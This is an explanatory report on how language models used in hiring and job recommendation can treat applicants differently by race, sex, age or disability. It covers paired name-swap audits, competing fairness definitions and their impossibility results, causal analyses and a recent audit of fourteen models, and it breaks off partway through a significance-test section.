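# Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Language Models Used for Hiring and Job Recommendation

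## How instruction-following models screen applicants and recommend jobs

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text and produce text in response to a prompt. Employers use them to summarise and score job applications and to help choose whom to interview. Job seekers use them to find vacancies and get career advice. Researchers who work on fairness in these uses study whether the output changes with a person's race, sex, age or disability when nothing relevant to the job has changed, and what developers and employers can do if it does.

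### Base models and post-training

Developers build an instruction-following model in two stages. They first train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word or part of a word in existing text. After each prediction, they adjust the numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a job posting and a résumé, a base model may simply write a second résumé, since another résumé could plausibly follow.

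Post-training turns the base model into an instruction-following model. Developers train it on example requests paired with good answers. They also ask people to compare answers to the same request, then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. For tasks with checkable results, such as arithmetic or programming, they can reward correct answers directly. Given the same posting and résumé and a request for a hiring recommendation, the model now writes one in the form the user asked for.

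Pretraining and post-training can each affect how a model treats demographic groups. Human writing associates occupations with certain groups, and a model trained to predict that writing learns the associations because they improve its predictions. Post-training can weaken these associations, leave them unchanged or overcorrect for them, depending on the examples and preferences that developers use. A finding about a base model may therefore not hold for the instruction-following model built from it, which is what recruiters and job seekers normally use.

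### From application to shortlist

*Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, a survey of 233 organisations conducted in 2023 by Liu, Eaton and colleagues, distinguishes five steps in hiring: finding candidates, collecting their information, evaluating it, scoring and ranking the candidates, and carrying out the decision. A language model can be used at any of these steps, but most fairness research concerns the middle of the process, where applications are assessed.

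The simplest way to screen an applicant with a language model is to use a single prompt. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses one that is typical of research in this area. It instructs the model to act as an HR manager screening an application, then gives the firm, job title, location and posting date, followed by one candidate's profile as structured data. The model must answer in one word, "yes" or "no", whether to offer a telephone interview. The study sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero so that the model always gives the most probable answer. An employer would probably describe the job more fully.

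The closing instruction in the prompt determines whether the model returns a yes/no answer, a score, a ranking or a summary. A yes/no answer doesn't show how close the decision was. A score keeps that information, but someone has to set a cut-off. A ranking makes each applicant's result depend on who else applied. A summary leaves the decision to the recruiter but determines which parts of the résumé the recruiter sees first.

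Employers with thousands of applicants often need a longer pipeline. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, who mostly work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe a representative one:

1. A language model converts the posting and each résumé into a common structure.
2. A separate embedding model turns each structured text into a vector, that is, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
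3. The software compares each résumé vector *r* with the posting vector *p* by their cosine similarity, (*r* · *p*) / (‖*r*‖ ‖*p*‖), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.
4. It sorts the applicants by this number and passes the top *K* to a recruiter.

The instruction-following model in this pipeline determines what the ranker receives but does not rank applicants itself. Because the shortlist is cut off at *K*, a tiny score change near the cut-off can lose someone an interview, even though a large change far from it makes no difference to the applicant. Yashwant and colleagues therefore test for changes in score and changes in the shortlist separately.

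### From profile to recommended job

A job seeker gives the model a profile, a work history or just a question, and the model may return a list of suitable job titles, a ranking of actual postings or written advice. The matching problem resembles the employer's, except that the person also has to want the job. *De-conflating Preference and Qualification* (Kan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separately predicts whether a candidate would apply and whether the candidate would pass the employer's screening. A recommender needs to consider both to avoid suggesting jobs that the person cannot get or does not want.

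Ordinary platform records make it hard to separate candidates' interest from their qualifications. A hire shows that the candidate had both, but a candidate who wasn't hired may never have seen the posting, may have seen it and passed it over, may have applied and failed the screening, or may have dropped out for an unrelated reason. This ambiguity can lead to unfair recommendations. For example, if few women on a platform have applied for welding jobs because the platform rarely showed them those jobs, a recommender that treats the missing applications as lack of interest will continue to show them few of those jobs.

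Kan and colleagues' remedy is to look for the jobs with the highest preference score among those whose qualification score reaches a minimum ε. In the final ranking each job receives the score

preference + λ × (qualification − ε),

where λ sets how heavily qualification counts. (For a fixed λ, the threshold ε shifts every job's score equally and leaves the order alone. It influences the ranking through the value of λ that training arrives at.) They tested the method on 5,000 candidates and 100 postings in computer science, using Llama-3-8B, a small model with public weights, which they had tuned for the task. Their measure was recall at five, the share of suitable jobs that appear among the first five recommendations. The tuned model reached 0.75 for preference and 0.77 for qualification. A language model that received only a prompt with four worked examples reached 0.34 and 0.38.

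This large difference probably overstates the benefit of tuning. The candidates and postings were synthetic, and the labels came from a scoring rule that experts then corrected. The tuned model had been trained on labels of exactly this kind, while the prompted model had seen four examples. It is still unknown how much a platform with real users would gain from tuning.

Many users give a general model only a prompt, but a job platform can also train a model further on its own records of views, applications and hires. A general model reflects its original training text and post-training. The platform's model also reflects the past behaviour of that platform's recruiters and users, including any discrimination in it. A test that finds no bias in a general model is therefore weak evidence about one tuned on platform records. Outside researchers can easily test general models, but platform records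 are usually private.

### How many employers use them

Adoption figures vary widely, partly because most surveys ask about "AI", which can include automated screening software that contains no language model. SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 39% of organisations used AI somewhere in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. (SHRM gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.) In a recap of the results, SHRM (2026) listed résumé screening, writing job postings and matching candidates to jobs among the common uses.

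Companies that sell résumé services report much higher figures, also for AI of any kind. Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026) found that 58% of 1,500 US hiring managers screened applications with AI, up from 35% in 2025. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions generally. In contrast, *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026), an academic study of New Jersey employers, concluded that AI use "remains modest" across all phases of hiring, though it is more common for non-managerial jobs than for managerial ones. This result fits SHRM's 27% better than the vendors' figures. In the 2023 survey by Liu and colleagues, 62% of organisations had at least one AI hiring tool, but 46% of those adopters never used AI for scoring or ranking.

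Figures for generative AI, the category that includes language models, are scarcer. Pin (2026), a recruiting-software vendor, cites a 2025 LinkedIn finding that 37% of recruiting professionals were integrating generative AI into their work. *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (Mearian, 2025) reports a survey by the testing company TestGorilla in which 21% of US organisations used generative AI to conduct at least initial interviews. Neither figure measures how many employers screen résumés with a language model. Data on job seekers are even scarcer. Fortune (2026) reports a LinkedIn survey in which both applicants and recruiters planned to use more AI, but this does not show how many applicants use it.

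### Protected attributes, proxies and the paired audit

Employment law restricts unequal treatment based on certain characteristics, known as protected attributes. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, sex, colour, religion and national origin, and a 1967 law protects people aged 40 or over (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*). Since 2020 the Supreme Court has also treated discrimination by sexual orientation or gender identity as a violation of the 1964 act.

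A résumé seldom states an applicant's sex, race or age outright, but it usually contains proxies for them. A first name can indicate sex and race, a graduation year indicates age, and a club or home address may also reveal such traits. Software can learn to use these proxies without anyone intending it. Yashwant and colleagues describe an internal recruiting tool at Amazon that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". Gao and colleagues note that applicants now allege discrimination by race, sex and age in a class action against the software company Workday.

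It is hard to prove from ordinary employment data that an attribute influenced a decision, because two applicants who look alike to a researcher may differ in ways the employer could see. Earlier researchers sent matched pairs of actors to interviews, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew what the study was about. The paired audit avoids both problems by using fictitious written applications that are equivalent except for an identity cue, most often the name. Researchers submit these applications and compare the responses.

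The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002, they answered newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs, usually with two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and checked them with people in Chicago, dropping names such as Maurice and Jerome that many people did not associate with the expected race.

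Kline and colleagues did this on a much larger scale, with entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They applied to as many as 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent eight applications to most jobs, in four Black–white pairs. They counted any contact from the employer within 30 days.

| | Bertrand and Mullainathan | Kline and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,870 | 83,643 |
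| Jobs | over 1,300 advertisements in Boston and Chicago | 11,114 jobs at 108 firms |
| Response rate, white names | 9.65% | 25.1% |
| Response rate, Black names | 6.45% | 23.0% |
| Gap in percentage points | 3.20 | 2.1 (adjusted for other characteristics) |
| Black rate divided by white rate | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The gaps are fairly close in percentage points but far apart as ratios, because the large companies replied to many more applicants of both races. The US four-fifths guideline treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, and only the earlier result falls below that threshold. Gao and colleagues use the later experiment as their human benchmark and quote its gap as 1.6 points, but Kline and colleagues' own headline estimate is 2.1.

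The averages in both experiments also hid some patterns. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, a stronger résumé raised the callback rate for white names from 8.5% to 10.8%, but for Black names only from 6.2% to 6.7%, a difference that could be chance. Kline and colleagues found no average gap between men and women, yet some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Applicants can partly escape such concentrated discrimination by applying elsewhere, but this would help less if many employers bought the same biased model.

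The method has limits that also apply to later studies of models. A callback is only the first step towards a job. A name is also an imperfect proxy for race, since most people's names are not highly distinctive and a name might also signal social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for a class effect using the education of mothers who chose each name, and found little relation between it and callbacks.

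Name bias can be tested with a cleaner comparison in a model than in an employer. Identical résumés under two names could make a human recruiter suspicious, so the field experiments varied the other details and relied on random assignment to balance them. A model that receives each application in a fresh prompt has no record of the previous one, so Gao and colleagues could give every model 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. If the model accepts only the white-named profile in *b* pairs and only the Black-named profile in *c* pairs, the gap is (*b* − *c*) / 24,024. Pairs in which both profiles get the same answer add nothing to the difference, so a model that accepts nearly everyone can show a small gap even if it favors one group.

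## What fairness can mean in hiring, and why the definitions conflict

A paired audit shows whether changing a name changes a decision. A screener can pass that audit and still select far fewer people from one group, or recommend people from that group less accurately. Researchers and regulators have therefore proposed several other criteria, each a reasonable reading of "fair". The criteria cannot all hold at once except in a few special cases, so anyone who wants a fair screener has to decide which ones matter most.

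### One screener measured four ways

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for the same job. Of these, 60 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. The share of qualified applicants in a group is its base rate, so the base rates are 0.6 and 0.3. A language model screens the applications and gives no weight to names or other identity cues. It selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones from each group.

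| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified, selected | 8 | 14 |
| Total selected | 56 | 38 |
| Qualified, rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 32 | 56 |

In the formulas below, *G* is an applicant's group, *Y* is 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not, and *Ŷ* is 1 if the screener selects the applicant.

The counterfactual fairness test is the standard behind paired audits. If *f*(*x*, *g*) is the model's output for an application *x* with identity cue *g*, the test requires

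*f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *b*) for every *x*.

The screener passes, because it ignores *g*. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) named this test "counterfactual token fairness" in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. They were studying toxic-comment detectors, some of which flagged "Some people are gay" but not "Some people are straight". The test needs no information about who is qualified, so it is easy to run on almost any model. It is also stricter than the average gap reported in most audits. If a model accepts only the white-named profile in 500 pairs and only the Black-named profile in another 500, the average gap is zero, but the name changed the outcome in all 1,000 pairs.

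A model that passes a fairness test on one output may still fail on another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate a salary and recommend jobs for male and female versions of the same résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, but the jobs recommended for those versions tilted only slightly towards management.

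Individual fairness broadens the same idea by requiring similar decisions for similar applicants. A model's predictions for applicants *i* and *j* should be close whenever the distance *d*(*i*, *j*) between them is small. Two applications that differ only in the name are at distance zero. Choosing *d* for other pairs is hard, because someone has to decide whether, for example, five years in the army are close to five years in logistics.

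Equal selection rates, also called demographic or statistical parity, require

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B).

Here the rates are 0.56 and 0.38, which gives an impact ratio of 0.38 / 0.56 = 0.68. That is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets out. Smaller differences can count too if they are statistically and practically significant. To check that a gap is not just chance, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a two-sample *z*-test. With selection rates *s* and applicant numbers *n*, they first pool the two groups,

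*p̂* = (*s*_A *n*_A + *s*_B *n*_B) / (*n*_A + *n*_B),

and then calculate

*z* = (*s*_A − *s*_B) / √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n*_A + 1/*n*_B)].

In the example, *p̂* is 0.47 and *z* is about 2.5. Chance alone would produce a value beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, so the gap is statistically significant. With 50 applicants per group and the same rates, *z* would be only 1.8.

Bommasani and colleagues count a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96, a narrower test than the regulation's. They also test each position separately, because the US guidelines apply job by job. At the hiring-software vendor they studied, selection rates across all applications passed the four-fifths rule for every racial group, but some individual positions failed it. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC),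 which enforces US employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, and the change is projected to take effect in January 2027.

Selection rates take no account of who is qualified. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a criterion that does, which they called equalized odds:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0.

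For *y* = 1, this compares true positive rates, the chance that a qualified applicant is selected. For *y* = 0, it compares false positive rates, the chance that an unqualified applicant is selected. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the true positive rates to match. The screener satisfies both versions by construction. Its true positive rate is 80% for both groups (48/60 and 24/30), and its false positive rate is 20% for both (8/40 and 14/70).

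Precision runs in the other direction, from the decision to the qualification. It is the share of selected applicants who are in fact qualified, and equal precision requires

P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = B).

The screener falls far short of this standard, with a precision of 86% (48/56) for group A and 63% (24/38) for group B. A recruiter who interviews the shortlist will notice that recommended candidates from group B prove unsuitable more often, and may start to discount the model's recommendations for that group.

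### Why unequal base rates force the choice

Even a well-built screener can produce the failures in this example. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains why, using a dispute about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reporters had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. The developer replied that a high-risk label implied about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ like this, equal precision rules out equal error rates.

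Her argument rests on one identity. If *p* is a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV its precision, then

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

In a group where a share *p* of applicants is qualified, true positives make up TPR × *p* of the group, where TPR is the true positive rate. Each true positive comes with an average of (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives, where PPV is the precision. Multiplying these two quantities and dividing by the unqualified share, 1 − *p*, gives a false positive rate of [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR. If both groups have the same precision and true positive rate, only the first factor can differ. It is 1.5 for group A and 0.43 for group B, so A's false positive rate must be 3.5 times B's, unless the screener never selects an unqualified applicant and both rates are zero.

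Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is

*s* = FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR).

If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when the screener selects unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones (TPR = FPR). Equal selection rates are compatible with equal precision, but when base rates differ, qualified applicants from the two groups then have different chances of selection. Suppose two groups have the same number of applicants, with 60 qualified in group A and 30 in group B. If an employer selects 30 people from each group and 24 of each 30 are qualified, a qualified applicant has a 40% chance of selection in group A and an 80% chance in group B.

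The next table shows what happens if the employer tries to repair the original screener. Each cell gives group A and then group B.

| | Original screener | Equal precision | Equal selection rates | Perfect screener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 56, 38 | 56, 28 | 56, 56 | 60, 30 |
| Impact ratio | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
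| False positive rate | 20%, 20% | 20%, 6% | 20%, 37% | 0%, 0% |
| Precision | 86%, 63% | 86%, 86% | 86%, 54% | 100%, 100% |

The repairs in the table are optimistic. To equalise precision, the employer would have to filter out ten unqualified applicants from group B without losing any qualified ones. To equalise selection rates, the employer would have to find all six qualified applicants from group B whom the model missed, and then add twelve unqualified ones. In the last column, a screener that makes no mistakes has a *lower* impact ratio than the original one, which illustrates an objection that Hardt and colleagues raise against equal selection rates. They add that an employer could satisfy the criterion by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other.

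Correcting a screener's unequal error rates can also make it fail the counterfactual fairness test. Hardt and colleagues propose setting a different cut-off for each group, but an applicant whose score falls between the two cut-offs then passes or fails depending on their group.

Many screeners return a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result about three conditions:

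- Calibration within groups: of the applicants in each group who receive a score of 0.7, for example, 70% are qualified.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified applicants have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: unqualified applicants have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or the base rates are equal. Let *u* be the average score of a group's qualified applicants and *v* that of its unqualified applicants. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *p* = *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*. The balance conditions make *u* and *v* the same for both groups. If the base rates differ, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives *u* − *v* = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every qualified applicant must score 1 and every unqualified applicant 0.

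Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly satisfy all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the model with a panel of recruiters would not avoid the conflict.

How much this conflict matters in practice depends on how far apart the base rates are. If 55 applicants in group B were qualified instead of 30, the same screener would select 53 applicants from that group, with an impact ratio of 0.95 and a precision of 83%. Few people would call that screener unfair on any of these measures. The conflict is serious when groups differ a lot in measured qualifications, so the way those qualifications were measured deserves scrutiny in such cases.

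### Whether "qualified" is measured fairly

The example so far has treated *Y* as known, but employers seldom know it. They see how people perform only after hiring them, so they can estimate precision among their hires but cannot tell how many good candidates they turned away. This makes the true positive rate almost impossible to calculate from ordinary hiring records. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing résumés whose relative strength they know in advance.

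Employers and vendors use substitutes instead, such as past hiring decisions, managers' ratings or resemblance to current staff. Pymetrics, the vendor in Bommasani and colleagues' study, has applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. An applicant therefore counts as "qualified" if their results resemble those of current employees. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether this predicts job performance, and they cite critics who doubt that it does.

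A biased label can make an unfair screener look fair. Suppose that, in the example, 45 applicants in group B could do the job well, but the employer recorded only 30 of them as qualified. The model selects 24 of those 30. It treats the other 15 as unqualified, and so selects only 20% of them, or three. Its actual true positive rate for group B is 27/45, or 60%, compared with 80% for group A, but an auditor who used the employer's records would report equal error rates.

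Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, make this objection to criteria that depend on the recorded outcome, *Y*. In their example, if police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, residents there are arrested more often for the same conduct, and a model with equal error rates on arrests reproduces that difference. Hardt and colleagues consider it a strength that their criterion always permits a perfect prediction of *Y*. Kusner and colleagues consider this a flaw, because if discrimination has affected *Y*, a perfect prediction of *Y* reproduces it.

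They therefore regard the impossibility results as partly irrelevant. They argue that if a protected attribute has influenced the outcome, the aim should be to predict a version of the outcome without that influence. Base rates for this corrected outcome would be equal across groups, so the fairness definitions would no longer conflict. Constructing the corrected outcome is difficult, however, because it requires a full account of how the attribute influenced the original.

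### Direct effects and effects through qualifications

Counts of selected and qualified people cannot show how a gap arose. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that two situations can produce identical statistics but have different causes, so no criterion that uses only those statistics can tell them apart. Causal definitions of fairness add assumptions about what influences what.

Kusner and colleagues' definition compares a person's actual result with the one the same person would have had as a member of another group. For an applicant in group *a* with application *x*, it requires

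P(*Ŷ*_{*G*←*a*} = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*_{*G*←*b*} = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *a*)

for every output *y* and every other group *b*. The subscript *G*←*b* means that *G* is set to *b* in the causal model and everything downstream of it changes accordingly. The calculation has three steps. The researcher first infers the person's unobserved background characteristics from the application, then changes the group, and finally works out what the application and the prediction would have been.

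The causal definition requires a different comparison from a name swap. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) illustrates the difference with a male loan applicant. One comparison changes only the entry for gender, while the other considers how his other details would have looked had he been a woman, since gender may have affected them. In hiring, a name swap might replace "Emily" with "Greg" but keep the career break, college and job titles, which may also change under the causal definition.

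Under the causal definition, a model can also be unfair even if it never sees a protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, the insurer overcharges them without knowing their race. The most direct way to satisfy the definition is to use only information that the protected attribute does not influence. Applied strictly, this would rule out most of the information a recruiter uses, since sex and race can affect schooling, experience and even the wording of a résumé.

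A less drastic option is to separate the routes by which identity affects a decision. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, do this for résumé screening. They distinguish a direct effect of identity from an effect through education and experience, which they call the business-necessity path, and an effect through name and address, which they call the redlining path. (Redlining was originally the practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods.) If *Y* now stands for the model's score, *x*₀ for female and *x*₁ for male, and *W* for the résumé details that sex may influence, then

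- total effect = E[*Y* with *x*₁] − E[*Y* with *x*₀]
- direct effect = E[*Y* with *x*₁, but *W* as under *x*₀] − E[*Y* with *x*₀]
- indirect effect = total effect − direct effect.

They then divide the indirect effect between the two paths, averaging over both orders in which qualifications and proxies can change. The order affects the split because the two may influence each other.

This analysis needs résumés in which identity and qualifications are related as they are in real life. Yu and colleagues generated 60,884 such résumés for five occupations, using US census surveys, a long-running household study and records of first names and surnames. Eight model set-ups scored the résumés from 0 to 100. Some were given text, and others were given an image of the résumé with or without a photograph. Combining the models, formats, occupations and two attributes, sex and race, gave 120 cases.

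In 53 cases, both the qualification path and the proxy path had a significant effect. Qualifications accounted for the whole disparity in six cases, and names and addresses accounted for all of it in another six. Six more showed no significant total effect because opposing direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled out. Someone who compared only average scores would have judged those models unbiased. Adding a photograph visibly increased the direct effect in eight of 20 comparisons.

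Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where neither the text nor a photograph openly showed the applicant's sex or race. They conclude that the models inferred these attributes from other details. But a model can respond only to what is on the résumé, so there should be no direct effect once every detail is held fixed. The measured effect probably comes from details that the statistical analysis captured only roughly. For example, the study merges variables with many values into broader categories, and a first name may carry more information than its category. The boundary between "direct" and "proxy" effects is therefore less reliable than the finding that something other than education and experience affected the scores. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method correctly measures a bias of known size that they deliberately add to a model.

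They state that their method cannot determine which paths are fair. In the worked example, if group membership affects qualifications, it lowers B's selection rate by 18 percentage points, entirely through the qualification path. An employer could defend that gap if the qualifications matter for the job. Someone who thinks unequal schools produced the gap may still object, and the causal analysis would be the same for both.

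### Disability and accommodation

For race, the usual ideal is that a model should respond the same way whatever the applicant's group. This ideal fits disability less well. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants unless doing so would cause undue hardship, and an accommodation is a difference in treatment. US law treats pregnancy similarly. Constangy's *The Big Ten*, a law firm's review of the EEOC's plans, notes that employers must now go beyond non-discrimination and accommodate pregnant workers.

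Suppose a model lowers the score of any applicant with a two-year gap in employment, and one applicant explains that she spent those two years recovering from a spinal injury. If the explanation doesn't affect her score, the model passes the counterfactual fairness test, which checks whether deleting the mention of the injury changes the score. But she may have a good claim that the employer should disregard the gap, and a model that disregarded it because of her injury would fail the test.

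The test is still useful for catching a penalty, which human employers often impose. Keita and colleagues cite an analysis of field experiments published between 2005 and 2020 that found discrimination against disabled applicants to be at least as severe as discrimination by ethnicity. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower after disability-related awards were added. A sensible requirement would be that disclosing a disability never hurts an applicant, and helps where an accommodation calls for it. Software can automatically check whether disclosure hurts an applicant, but whether it should help depends on the person and the job, so a human needs to decide.

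Group statistics are not much help either. The guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule do not cover age or disability (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000). Many disabled applicants also do not disclose their disability, and those who do have very different needs. A screener could select disabled applicants at the average rate and still reject nearly every blind applicant.

### Fairness to job seekers, employers and postings

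When an employer screens applicants, the applicants are the people at risk of unfair treatment. A platform that recommends jobs also has to consider fairness to employers, whose postings compete for the limited places near the top of each list.

Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, distinguish fairness to users from fairness to items. The first means that people with comparable histories should get similar recommendations whatever their sex or age. The second concerns how often each posting appears. They note that methods designed for items do not carry over to users, so a platform that has balanced how often its postings appear may still steer women away from engineering.

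The two aims can also conflict. If 100 job seekers each see five recommendations drawn from ten postings, equal exposure would give each posting 50 of the 500 places. If one of the jobs is a good match for 90 of the job seekers, 40 of them will miss a good lead, while the employers behind the other nine postings gain visibility. But spreading people across postings can also help job seekers. If all 90 saw the job and applied, 89 would not get it, and some of them might have done better applying for a less popular one.

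The definitions used for screening can also apply to job recommendation if "qualified" is replaced with a suitable criterion, such as wanting the job. In an advertising example, Kleinberg and colleagues take balance for the positive class to mean that women who truly want to see an advertisement should get the same average score as men who do. For jobs, this would mean showing welding jobs as readily to women who would like to be welders as to men who would. This does not require equal numbers of men and women to see the job, but it does require the platform to know what people want, which its own records do not reliably show.

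Identical recommendations are easier to test for, but they are a crude standard because a recommender could give every group the same poor list. Attempts to correct a recommender can also go too far. Rotar and colleagues found that instructing a model to avoid bias sometimes led it to overpromote particular groups.

### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

The formulas reflect an older disagreement about whether fairness concerns how an employer treats each applicant or how groups fare overall. One argument for equal treatment is that an applicant from group A who is better qualified than a rival from group B has done nothing to deserve a lower chance, and a group average doesn't justify giving that person one. Equal treatment is also easy to check, since anyone with access to a model can swap names and compare the results without knowing applicants' race or future performance. Pressure for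 equal outcomes can also lead employers to use the attributes they should ignore. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the Federal Trade Commission made this argument when it stopped bringing cases based on unequal outcomes alone, saying that such cases in effect require companies to decide by race.

One reason to look at outcomes is that a hiring criterion can treat everyone identically and still have no good reason behind it. A rule against employment gaps, for example, can exclude many more women than men without mentioning sex. Comparing selection rates will detect this, while swapping the names on applications will not. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that an unequal outcome is a reason to ask whether the screen measures what the job requires.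 This demands less than equal outcomes would, and it matters more for software whose decisions even the employer may be unable to explain. Chouldechova sets equal selection rates aside for criminal justice but considers them well suited to employment.

The outcome argument is strongest where the evidence for the selection criteria is weak, as it is in much of current résumé screening. An employer can defend a low impact ratio by showing that the scores predict performance equally well in both groups, but not by showing only that the model ignores names. In the worked example, that defence depends on whether 30 or 45 people in group B can do the job. If 45 can, a screener that recognised them all as qualified, with the same error rates as before, would select 47 applicants from group B. The impact ratio would then be 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule without any adjustment for group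 membership.

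## Experiments that change only the applicant's identity

In the broadest recent paired audit of language models, Gao and colleagues found that only the oldest of 14 models favoured white names, while many newer ones slightly favoured Black names and women. Other experiments partly contradict these results, mostly because the researchers asked the models for a different output or looked at race and gender together.

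### Fourteen models, one set of applications

Gao and colleagues took 6,006 entry-level US job postings, chosen to resemble those of the large companies in Kline and colleagues' field experiment, and wrote four pairs of profiles for each. The profiles in a pair differed only in the applicant's name, and the model accepted or rejected each one. For the gender test, the researchers compared male and female names of the same race, which gave 48,048 pairs per model.

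In the table below, positive gaps favour white or male names and negative gaps favour Black or female names. An asterisk marks a gap significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Pairs with only the white name accepted | Pairs with only the Black name accepted | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
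| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37* | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40* | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
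| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60* | −0.67* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01* | −0.84* |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by about as much as the human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment did. No model from 2024 or later did so. Ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favoured women. OpenAI's models went from favouring white names to slightly favouring Black names (GPT-4o-mini) and then to no significant gap (GPT-5.4-mini). Size may also matter, since the smaller of the two Llama models had the largest gap in favour of Black names and the larger had almost none. The panel's recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all smaller or cheaper versions. Employers with thousands of applications might well choose these, but the results may not apply to the same companies' largest models.

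### From disagreeing pairs to a significance test

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the 953 and 443 pairs with differing answers give a race gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

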